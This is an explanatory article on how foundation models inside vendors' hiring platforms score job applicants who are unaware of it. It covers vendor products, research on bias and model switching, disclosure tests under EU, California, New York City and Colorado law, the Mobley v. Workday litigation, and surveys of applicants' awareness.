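# Knowing when an AI model has judged you through someone else's product

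## How a model comes to judge someone through another company's product

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other companies build into their own products. Most people know these models through their makers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Claude, but the same models also run inside software sold under other companies' names. Hiring platforms use them to score CVs, customer service systems use them to sort complaints and refund requests, and social networks use them to label posts that may break the rules. Each of these outputs is a model judgment, meaning a score, ranking, label, recommendation or decision about a person that affects how that person is treated, whether or not the law would regard the model as having decided anything.

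Four parties are involved. The model developer trains the foundation model and sells access to it, or releases it for others to run. The vendor builds a product around the model, such as a hiring platform. The deployer, such as an employer, a shop or an online platform, uses that product on people. The model judges the affected person, who usually has no contract with the vendor or the model developer.

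### One application, step by step

Teresa, an invented applicant, has run the night shift in a warehouse for six years and applies to a supermarket chain for a job as a logistics coordinator. She uploads her CV and fills in a form on the chain's careers page, which has the chain's logo and colours. The chain rents a hiring platform that supplies the form and stores her answers, but nothing on the screen draws attention to the platform.

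Another 999 people apply for the same vacancy. That is a lot, but less unusual than it used to be. Recruiters process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting-software company Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026).

When the recruiter opened the vacancy, they entered three criteria: three years in logistics, experience of supervising staff and working knowledge of stock-control software. The platform now combines these criteria with the text of Teresa's CV and a standing instruction from the vendor, such as "act as a recruiter, assess this candidate against the requirements, return a score from 0 to 100 and two sentences of reasons". It sends the combined text, called a prompt, to the foundation model. A few seconds later, the model returns a score of 71 and a short rationale, which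 is that Teresa has solid supervisory experience but her CV doesn't mention stock-control software. The platform repeats this process for every applicant.

The recruiter sees a list sorted by score. At three minutes a CV, reading all 1,000 would take 50 hours, and reading 50 takes two and a half. The recruiter therefore opens only the top 50, the lowest of which scored 84. Teresa ranks 212th, so her CV goes unread. Once the chain has filled the post, the recruiter selects the 950 unopened applications, and the platform sends each applicant the same polite rejection email in the chain's name.

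Teresa's rejection resulted from both human choices and the model's ranking. The recruiter chose to stop at 50, and the chain chose how many hours to give the recruiter. Given those choices, the order of the list determined the outcome for 95% of the applicants. The vendor can still truthfully tell its customers that a human makes the final decision.

| Step | Model developer | Vendor | Employer | Teresa |
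|---|---|---|---|---|
| She applies | Nothing | Her form and CV | A new application | The employer's careers page |
| The platform builds the prompt | The text, perhaps without her name; nothing if the model runs on someone else's servers | The whole prompt | Its own criteria | Nothing |
| The model returns 71 | One output among millions | Score, rationale, which model it called | Score and rationale, if the recruiter opens her profile | Nothing |
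| The recruiter works down the list | Nothing | The list and the recruiter's clicks | The list and 50 CVs | Nothing |
| The email goes out | Nothing | A record of the email | A closed vacancy | A standard rejection from the employer |

The column on the right is so empty because information about the scoring goes to the companies that have contracts with each other. The employer has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model developer or with a cloud company that hosts the model. Teresa has no contract with any of these suppliers. The vendor sells employers a careers page that looks like their own, and the rationale is a feature for recruiters, who are the paying users. The model developer could not tell her anything useful, since all it might hold is a CV and a list of criteria, with no sign of which employer is asking. Only the employer both deals with Teresa and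 knows that software scored her.

### What vendors sell

Real products come close to this. *AI Resume Review*, Dominoni's help article for customers of the hiring company Spark Hire, describes a tool that marks each of the employer's requirements as missing, partially met or fully met. The tool combines the marks into an overall fit, from low to strong, then ranks the candidates and gives the recruiter an explanation. Dominoni stresses that the hiring team always makes the final decision, but also advises customers to put the tool first in the workflow "to replace the manual screening" and says they can advance suitable candidates automatically.

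Spark Hire has an option called strict match, which gives a low fit to anyone who misses even one "Must" requirement, whatever else they offer. If Teresa's recruiter had turned it on for stock-control software, she would have been rated a low fit despite her six years of night shifts. Employers can also skip the human review that would otherwise follow. Spark Hire names OpenAI as its model supplier in the FAQ of a page for employers.

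Other vendors ask the model for a yes-or-no judgment. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a feature in three of its hiring products, Lever, JazzHR and Jobvite. The software removes identifying details from the CV, then instructs an outside model to act as a recruiter and disregard age, race, gender and disability. The model returns a yes or no on whether the candidate fits, with an explanation, and does not compare the candidate with others. In Ashby's version, employers write their own criteria and the model returns "Meets" or "Does not Meet" for each one.

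The form in which a model is asked for its judgment and the order in which it sees candidates can change who gets through. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for the judgment in six forms. Numerical scores generally picked up differences in qualifications better than a plain pass or fail. When a model had to choose between two CVs, their order significantly altered its choice.

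### What changes with a foundation model

Software sorted job applicants long before foundation models existed. The simplest kind is the keyword filter, which Axios reports employers still use. An applicant who writes "reach truck" fails a filter that looks for "forklift". The method is crude, but anyone who knows the list of words can work out the result by hand.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor of purpose-built software for scoring job applicants. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022, with an average of 2,404 applications per position. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured things like processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a separate statistical model, using the game results of at least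 50 of the client's current employees in the role as examples of what to look for and random profiles from its database for contrast. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, with above 0.5 meaning "recommend" and below it "do not recommend". It did not recommend the applicant in 41.8% of applications.

A foundation model needs none of that preparation. Employ does no training on hiring outcomes. It gives the model the job description and the CV, and says there is "no formula or set of 'boxes'" for the candidate to tick. This attracts buyers, and *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points to the models' ability to parse unstructured text and write readable reasons. A model can connect "reach truck" with "forklift" without anybody having listed the synonym. An employer who wants something different can rewrite a sentence, and Employ's software re-evaluates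 the candidates whenever the job description changes. The drawback is that nobody can work out the result by hand any more. The model's written reasons only partly make up for this, since Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often didn't match their stated justifications.

A less obvious difference may be the most important one for Teresa. Someone who applied through pymetrics had to play games on another company's site, so they at least knew that something was measuring them. A foundation model works from the CV she would have sent anyway, so the judgment adds no step and leaves no trace on her side of the process.

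One model can also be used in many products. If Teresa applies to five chains through three platforms, all three may be sending her CV to the same developer's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a labour market in which every firm ranks applicants with the same model, as could happen if they all bought from one service provider. It compares this with markets in which firms use different models, and measures how many applicants are rejected by every firm. Using different models protects applicants less than one might hope, because the models' errors are correlated too. Companies can also share models in older software. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company, but those were models for particular jobs from one vendor, whereas competing vendors in unrelated industries can all build on the same foundation model.

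The vendor can replace the model, because the rest of the product only sends it text and gets text back. The United Nations University's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* describes the university's research prototype, which can rerun the same candidate through models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others to compare the results. Commercial vendors switch models permanently as a normal part of business. Employ writes that "we do not send notifications to customers" when it switches models, unless it considers the change relevant to them. It does check accuracy against its own test set, which should catch a model that is plainly worse.

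Switching to a model that is equally good on average can still change whose CV gets read, however, because two models can rank candidates equally well while one gives lower scores. Suppose Teresa's chain opens every CV that scores 65 or more, so a recruiter reads hers, which scored 71. If the vendor then switched to a model that gave the same CV 62, the recruiter would not open it. The chain would need to lower its threshold to keep the same standard, but nobody would have told it to, and the recruiter's screen might not show that the model had changed.

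### How common this is

The best recent figures are for hiring, and they count "AI" in general. None of them isolates foundation models.

SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it anywhere in HR. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used it in HR. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in its main text and 1,722 in its methodology note.) Some of the 27% don't use AI to judge anyone, because common uses include scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements.

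The figure is probably too high for employers at large. In SHRM's sample, 62% of organisations used AI somewhere, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18% of all US firms use it in any business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Those estimates come from a Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses, though only around one business in ten replied. SHRM's respondents work at organisations that have HR staff, which tend to be bigger. But bigger employers also receive more of the applications, so the SHRM figure may be more relevant to an applicant. In Britain, the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026) from CIPD, the professional body for HR, describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited".

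Surveys from companies with something to sell give much higher numbers. Resume Genius, which sells a CV builder, found in June 2026 that 58% of American hiring managers used AI to screen CVs and 87% used it at some stage of recruitment. It reports the sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another. Resume Genius gains when applicants believe that software will read their CVs first, so these figures deserve less weight.

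The vendor surveys also differ on how often a machine rejects applicants before a human sees them, the question that matters most to someone like Teresa. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports another 2026 survey by Resume Genius, in which 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey, apparently from the rival CV builder MyPerfectResume, in which 65% said AI rejected applicants automatically before a human saw them. The wording may explain part of the gap. Teresa's recruiter, who never opened 950 applications but did press the button, could honestly answer either way.

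### Three reasons for not knowing

Teresa has no idea that a model scored her. That could be true for any of three reasons, and they need different remedies.

The simplest reason people don't know a model has judged them is that nobody told them. In the June survey by Resume Genius, 20% of hiring managers said their organisation did not tell candidates about its use of AI in interviews or evaluations, and another 26% said it did so only sometimes. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls this "shallow opacity", where the person being judged doesn't know but the institution using the system could find out. A rule requiring employers to give notice before or at the time of the judgment addresses this directly.

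Alternatively, somebody did tell applicants, but in a place where Teresa would never look. Spark Hire explains its CV review to candidates in an article in its own help centre. An applicant who has seen only a supermarket's logo would have to learn which vendor the supermarket uses before she could find it. Both Spark Hire and Employ leave it to the employer to tell candidates. Employ says employers often do this in the job description or on the careers site, and since its autumn 2025 release it has switched on an AI disclaimer by default for Lever customers who use any of the product's AI features. These notices are much closer to where applicants look. Still, a sentence near the bottom of a long job advertisement lets an employer say that it disclosed the use of AI, and most applicants say that they never knew. A duty to give notice does little here unless it also covers where the notice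 goes and how prominent it is.

Finally, the employer may not know either. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) notes that recruiters use general-purpose models for ad hoc decisions as well as through hiring platforms. A recruiter can, for example, paste ten CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best three. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports more generally that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. If Teresa asked the head of HR at such a firm whether AI had assessed her, they might sincerely but wrongly say no.

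Perhaps more often, the employer knows that a model scored Teresa but not which one. An Employ customer who turned on Talent Fit last year may have had two or three models since. In Müller's shallow opacity, the institution dealing with the person could find the answer by itself. Here the employer would have to ask the vendor, and the vendor would need to have kept a record of which model and version scored her CV on the day she applied.

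## What counts as being judged by a model

Teresa's score of 71 was a model judgment because it was an evaluation, it was about her, it came from a model rather than a rule somebody had written down, and it affected how the supermarket chain treated her.

An output affects how a company treats someone if a different output could have led the company to act differently at any stage, such as by changing who looked at an application or for how long. The final outcome need not change. Favourable outputs count too, so the model also judged the applicant who got the job. But if the platform had stored Teresa's score where no recruiter saw it and no software used it, the score would not have been a judgment in this sense.

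"About her" also covers things a person has made or said. When a model labels someone's post as abusive and the platform hides it, the model has in practice judged the author, because the author loses the audience.

### Talking to a model and reading what it wrote

Talking to a model or reading something it wrote is easy to confuse with being judged by one. If the chain's careers page has a chatbot and Teresa asks it whether the job involves night shifts, she is talking to a model, but it isn't evaluating her. If a model drafted her rejection email, the email still only passes on an outcome that the ranking and the recruiter had already produced. The model that judged Teresa is the one that scored her, and she never talked to it or read its output.

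The three can overlap. If the chatbot asked Teresa about her experience and a model then graded her answers, she would be talking to a model and being judged by one. A notice in the chat window that reads "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would cover only the conversation, so she could reasonably assume that a person would read the transcript. Laws that make companies identify their chatbots or label text that a model wrote would not require them to tell Teresa about her score.

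### How much the model has to matter

Disclosure laws don't cover every judgment a model makes. They apply only when the software contributes enough to a decision, and that threshold varies widely from law to law.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has the strictest wording. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it covers decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects or affect the person significantly. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the phrase "based solely on automated processing" as a long-standing concern. Taken literally, the phrase would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" at the end.

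The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the duty to explain the score would fall only on the bank, which could not explain it. Teresa's employer and its vendor are in much the same position.

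The judges did not set a percentage for how strongly a decision must rely on a score. They relied on the German court's description of what banks did, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The ruling was about credit, but it covers scores that a third party uses "to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship", which includes employment.

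The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". They define "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, so the test is not much broader than "solely". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who clicks "confirm" without looking would therefore not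 count. If a recruiter meets all three conditions, the regulations don't cover the tool, however much its score influences the decision.

New York City's law on hiring software has a test based on weight. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules then limit that phrase to three situations:

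- The employer relies solely on the output, "with no other factors considered".
- The output is one of several criteria but is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set".
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

If an employer gives the model's score 40% of the weight and interviews 60%, the tool falls outside the rules. If the score still gets 40% but two other criteria get 30% each, the tool falls inside them.

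Colorado's threshold is much lower. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a tool's output must "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how the decision is made. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. Unlike in California, the tool stays in scope even if a person carefully reviews its output. The bill defines "meaningful human review" as something a person can ask for after an adverse outcome.

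The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Article 26(11) applies to high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions related to natural persons", and the Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses. Almost any hiring tool assists in decisions, so the main dispute is over whether it is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems meant for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a human has already completed, for spotting deviations from past decisions, or for a preparatory task. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

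### Four hard cases

Teresa's ranking is one hard case, since the recruiter opened the top 50 CVs and rejected the other 950 unread. In one variant of this process, the model writes a five-line summary of each CV, without a score, and the recruiter reads only the summaries. In another, the model marks each applicant "advance" or "reject", and the recruiter agrees 98 times out of 100. In the last, the form asks for years of experience in logistics, and the employer has set the platform to reject anyone who enters fewer than three.

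The table applies the wording of each test to these cases. Where an entry is "probably", a court could reasonably go the other way.

| Test | Ranked list, bottom unopened | Summary without a score | Recommendation nearly always accepted | Employer's cut-off, merely applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, "solely", read with SCHUFA | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered if no human considers the rejections |
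| California, "replace" or "substantially replace" | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if the recruiter doesn't analyse each case | Covered if no human considers the rejections |
| New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if the recommendation outweighs each other criterion or overrules them | Not covered |
| Colorado, "materially influence" | Covered | Not covered, unless it contains an inference that sways the decision | Covered | Probably covered |
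| EU AI Act, "assist in making decisions" | Covered | Possibly exempt as a preparatory task | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Model judgment | Yes | No, unless it evaluates the person | Yes | No |

The recruiter made no decision about Teresa in particular, although the employer's best argument is that the recruiter chose where to stop on the ranked list and pressed the button. The New York rules also give an example in which an employer uses a tool "only to screen at an early point in the application process", and the tool still needs an audit.

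If the recruiter had instead glanced at each of the other 950 CVs for ten seconds, it would have taken a little over two and a half hours. The employer could then argue under the GDPR, California's regulations and New York's rules that a person had also assessed those applicants, although ten seconds is weak support for a claim to have analysed a CV. The glance would make no difference under the Colorado bill or the AI Act, because the ranking would still have shaped the decision.

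The tests come closest to agreeing on summaries, but they may agree on the wrong answer. Colorado exempts software that summarises information for human review and does not produce a score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference that materially influences an outcome". The exemption seems sensible for a tool that turns two pages into five lines, but what those lines omit can decide the outcome. If they leave out that Teresa ran the night shift, and the recruiter rejects her for lack of supervisory experience, the omission has led to her rejection even though the model evaluated nothing. The definition of model judgment misses this case too, because it depends on the form of the output.

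The exemption also depends on what the summary contains. "Six years in a warehouse, the last four on nights" condenses a CV, but "Solid supervisor, weak on software" evaluates a person, even though it uses words instead of a number. A foundation model will write either kind of summary, depending on a sentence in the vendor's prompt.

A recruiter who agrees with the model's recommendations 98% of the time may be approving whatever the screen shows, or the model may be good at finding the people the recruiter would have chosen anyway. The time the recruiter spends on each recommendation is better evidence of which is happening. Someone who gets through 200 recommendations in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. What the recruiter does when the model is plainly wrong is even better evidence, and an employer could test this by slipping a few bad recommendations into the queue.

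The tests treat this ambiguity differently. In the SCHUFA case, the judges looked at how regularly a low score led to refusal, so a high rate of refusals after low scores counts against the employer. Under California's definition, a recruiter who studies every file and agrees every time still counts as involved. New York's rules depend on how much weight the recruiter gave the recommendation, which perhaps only the recruiter knows. In Colorado, a recommendation that the recruiter followed only half the time could still materially influence the outcome.

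The cut-off may meet the two tests that are hardest to meet in the other cases. The GDPR and California's regulations apply to automated processing of any kind, so a rule as simple as "reject if under three years" can qualify if no human considers the result. Colorado's definition also covers any technology that uses computation to produce an output such as a classification, and its exception for spreadsheets applies only to those that "require human analysis". In New York, however, the computer must at least partly identify the inputs or their relative importance, whereas with a fixed rule the employer does this. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system under the EU Act must be one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and comparing two numbers is hardly inference.

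### The vendor's AI and the employer's criteria

The cut-off seems simple because the employer chose the rule and the software added nothing. In real products, the employer's decisions are usually mixed with what the software contributes, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on separating the two. It is a discrimination case in a US federal court in California, so the judge has been deciding who may be liable rather than who must be told. But she has had to work out when a vendor's software takes part in a decision, and her reasoning doesn't depend on whether the software contains a foundation model.

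Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, the vendor, not the employers.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that a software vendor is not an employer under the discrimination laws. Those laws also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated applicant screening to Workday's tools. On his account, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, so it was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth", Lin wrote.

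She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts workers by date of birth and filters out everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet has not taken part in the decision. At the hearing she had also asked Workday about a harder example, in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know that it does. If vendors could not be agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. A similar gap worried the judges in the SCHUFA case, where one company also made the decision while another knew how the software reached its result.

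Lin applied the spreadsheet comparison again when she let Mobley's age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants, in the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The group consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant. The group excludes people screened only on criteria "specifically selected by the employer alone", even if the screening ran on Workday.

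The distinction is clear so far. When an employer applies a three-year minimum to a number Teresa typed into a form, that is the employer's own act, while the vendor can answer for a score from its AI.

Many products fall between the two. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the employer's job posting and the applicant's materials, then reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The employer wrote the posting, but the AI decides whether the CV satisfies it. Workday said that it does not recommend anyone. Lin replied that a "low" score could count as denying the applicant a recommendation. If that reasoning holds, a model judged Teresa even though her recruiter chose the requirement for "working knowledge of stock-control software", because the model decided whether she met it.

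A cut-off that the employer applies to a model's score also counts as a model judgment. If the chain rejects everyone under 65, the chain has chosen the number, but the model determines who falls below it. Both the New York rules and the Colorado bill would cover this, since the score alone determines who is rejected. Calling it "the employer's cut-off" would be accurate but would leave out the model's role, which is what matters to the applicant.

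In June 2026, Lin went further on one point under California's own discrimination law. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent depends on whether its customers were liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The company can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. As in her 2024 ruling, she assumed that the allegations were true.

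The court has not decided whether any of the tools discriminate or what counts as a recommendation. Lin asked whether anything less than "strong" should count as a denial. Workday may still show that its AI mostly carries out employers' preferences, but Lin left that question for a later stage. On 10 November 2026, the company asked her to bar the applicants from suing as a class and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that each customer switches on and configures the tools. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

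### Who decides whether the test is met

All of these tests depend on facts that the companies hold, and the company that would have to make the disclosure usually makes the first assessment. In New York, the employer decides whether the model's score outweighs its other criteria, and in California, it decides whether its recruiters' reviews are thorough enough to count as involvement. Under the AI Act, the vendor itself decides whether its system is exempt under Article 6(3), and if it decides so, it has to document that assessment before putting the system on the market. Whether the employer has to tell Teresa then depends on an assessment she never sees, made by a vendor she has never heard of.

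An HR manager who believes that recruiters look carefully at every application will sincerely conclude that the software does not replace them. But the manager also has an incentive to believe this, because the opposite conclusion would mean notices, paperwork and perhaps complaints, and an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to object.

Companies can also change a product so that it falls outside the legal definition. An employer in New York could add a criterion with the same weight as the score. A vendor in Colorado could replace the score with a paragraph that stops just short of a recommendation. Recruiters might then choose much the same people as before, but the duty to tell applicants would disappear. Wording like Colorado's is harder to avoid than New York's because it covers any inference that materially influences the outcome, but someone still has to decide what counts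 as an inference.

Under the Colorado bill, a company that makes a component, such as a foundation model, doesn't count as a "developer" if somebody builds the component into a covered tool "without the actual knowledge" of its maker. This is fair to a company that sells access to a general-purpose model and cannot watch every use, but it also gives the company a reason not to find out how its model is used.

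In the Workday case, the affected people have to establish the facts themselves. To belong to the age group, they must show that the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that "there is no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority. Any evidence is in the customers' accounts. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could identify an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented. But according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court has since refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing.

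Workday also says that the applicants describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and at the nearly 500 that had not. It gives this as a reason to doubt that its AI caused the rejections, but one would also expect it if applicants cannot tell from the reply whether a model scored them.

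## What people know about the judgments made of them

Applicants usually cannot tell from a rejection email whether a model scored them, but many have a belief about it anyway. Surveys of those beliefs are easy to misread because "knowing about AI in hiring" can mean several different things.

Teresa may know that employers use models to sort CVs. This is general awareness, and she can have it without knowing whether a model judged her own application. Case awareness is knowing that a model judged you on a particular occasion. Teresa would have it if the supermarket chain had told her about her score of 71. Knowledge of model identity is also knowing which model and version produced the score.

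She could also be wrong. Suppose she had applied to a family haulage firm too, and the owner personally read all 30 CVs and turned her down. If she assumes that software rejected her, that is mistaken suspicion, the belief that a model judged you when none did. She would give a researcher the same answer as someone whom software had rejected. A person who blames AI for every rejection will sometimes be right, but only by luck. They lack case awareness because they can't tell which rejections involved AI.

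| Survey question | What the answers measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Have you heard of employers using AI to assess applicants? | General awareness | Whether a model has judged the respondent |
| Did anyone tell you that AI would assess you? | Notices that people saw and remember | Notices they missed or forgot, and judgments they never learned of |
| Do you think AI rejected you? | Suspicion | Whether the suspicion is right |
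| Which model assessed you? | Beliefs about model identity | Whether the belief is right |

A survey alone can answer the first question, but the other three also require checking the survey responses against a record of what happened.

### General awareness

*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a Pew Research Center report, describes an early US survey in which 61% of respondents had heard nothing at all about AI in hiring (UPI, 2023). Pew surveyed 11,004 US adults from 12 to 18 December 2022 (Virtualization Review, *AI in the Workplace*, 2023). ChatGPT was less than two weeks old when the survey began, so the figure is now historical. The later surveys below asked different questions, and none of them updates it.

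The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 97% were at least aware of AI and 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months (DSIT, 2026). But someone can use a chatbot every day without learning that a bank or an employer uses a model to assess them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 about eight uses of AI. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan. 93% had heard of driverless cars, even though these were not yet part of everyday life in Britain and lenders were already using the loan tools. People had heard about the uses that the news covers, and software that works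 out of sight gets little coverage.

This survey is stronger than most in this area because its panel recruits people at random and 62% of those invited took part. Its questions were about AI in general, not foundation models specifically, and much of the software that assesses loans is older than those models. The first wave, in 2022/23, asked about AI in job applications, according to Modhvadia and Sippy, two of the project's researchers, but the second wave covered fewer uses and dropped that one.

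For British jobseekers in 2026, the closest evidence comes from focus groups run by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK. ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that people "don't always know how AI and automation are being used". That is believable, but focus groups cannot show how many people it applies to.

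### Who remembers being told

Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in the datafied workplace*, came closer to measuring case awareness by asking people about AI they had encountered themselves, as job applicants or at work. Their main sample has 4,024 respondents from the EU, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, who answered in November 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

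The central question was "When interacting with AI applications, have you been informed about its use?" Of the respondents, 1,837 (45.7%) said yes, 1,096 (27.2%) said no and 1,091 (27.1%) did not remember. The share who received a notice could therefore be anywhere from 46%, if none of the last group had received one, to 73%, if all of them had. Whether someone forgot a notice or never received one may make little difference to them, since a notice they cannot recall does not help them question a rejection.

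The 1,096 who said no knew they had dealt with AI even though nobody had told them. Some may have recognised the software. Others may have realised it from the questionnaire, which mentioned LinkedIn and gave examples such as screening applications and conducting interviews. Rigotti and colleagues report that a notable proportion of respondents realised they had dealt with AI only after seeing such examples.

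Those who had received a notice mostly got it in time. About 91% of them heard before the interaction, some of them again afterwards. The contents were thinner on anything a person could act on:

- 71% learned why the organisation was using AI.
- 61% learned how it would use their personal data.
- 48% learned how the AI application was used.
- 23% learned that they could ask for further clarification.
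- 19% learned that they could object to processing without human involvement.

Job applicants were much less likely than workers to say they had been given a notice, although the paper does not give the rates directly. Of the people who said they got one, 14% had met AI only in recruitment and 86% only at work. These percentages describe the make-up of the group that got a notice, not the share of applicants or workers who got one. The sample also had far more workers, with 2,560 people who had met AI only at work and 1,008 only in recruitment.

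The rates for each group follow from one more figure. Among those who said no and those who did not remember, 40% had met AI only in recruitment. Call the number who said yes Y. The recruitment-only respondents are then 14% of Y plus 40% of everyone else:

0.14 × Y + 0.40 × (3,568 − Y) = 1,008

This gives Y ≈ 1,612. The two rates are then:

- **Recruitment only:** 0.14 × 1,612 ≈ 226 people said yes, and 226 ÷ 1,008 ≈ 22%.
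- **Workplace only:** 0.86 × 1,612 ≈ 1,386 people said yes, and 1,386 ÷ 2,560 ≈ 54%.

The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the true rates could be about 21% to 24% for recruitment and 52% to 56% for the workplace. The gap between them is far too large for rounding to explain.

Rigotti and colleagues suggest that employers tell their workers more because they already have a contract with them, whereas dealings with applicants are brief. Another reason may be that the workplace group includes people who used AI for training or to improve their performance. Someone has to tell people about a training tool before they can use it, but software that scores Teresa's CV works just as well if she never hears of it.

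The same reversal changes how the paper's finding on age looks. The paper reports that 87% of those who said yes were under 40, which it calls a substantially larger share than the over-40s, but 86% of the whole sample was under 40. Calculated from the counts, about 46% of the younger respondents and 41% of the older ones said yes, a small difference. The gap between the sexes is bigger, with roughly 52% of men and 40% of women saying yes.

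The sample isn't representative of Europeans, since it is young and 71% have at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers chose this mix because such people are more likely to look for work online and to encounter AI in their jobs. These participants are probably also better than average at noticing AI, so a representative sample might do worse.

A more serious limit is that people could only answer about AI they knew of. The question was also about "interacting" with an AI application, and Teresa would not say she had done that, since she uploaded a CV and filled in a form. The study therefore probably misses the cases where people know least, and the 22% is a rate among applicants who had some idea that AI was there. Rigotti and colleagues say that they measured reported awareness and did not verify anyone's exposure. They also left "AI" undefined, so an answer could refer to a foundation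 model, a game-based test or LinkedIn's job suggestions.

### AI interviews

AI interviews are a much more visible kind of judgment, because the applicant has to take part. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) reports a survey of 2,950 active jobseekers in five countries. Of the 1,200 in the United States, 63% said an AI had interviewed them, up 13 percentage points in six months.

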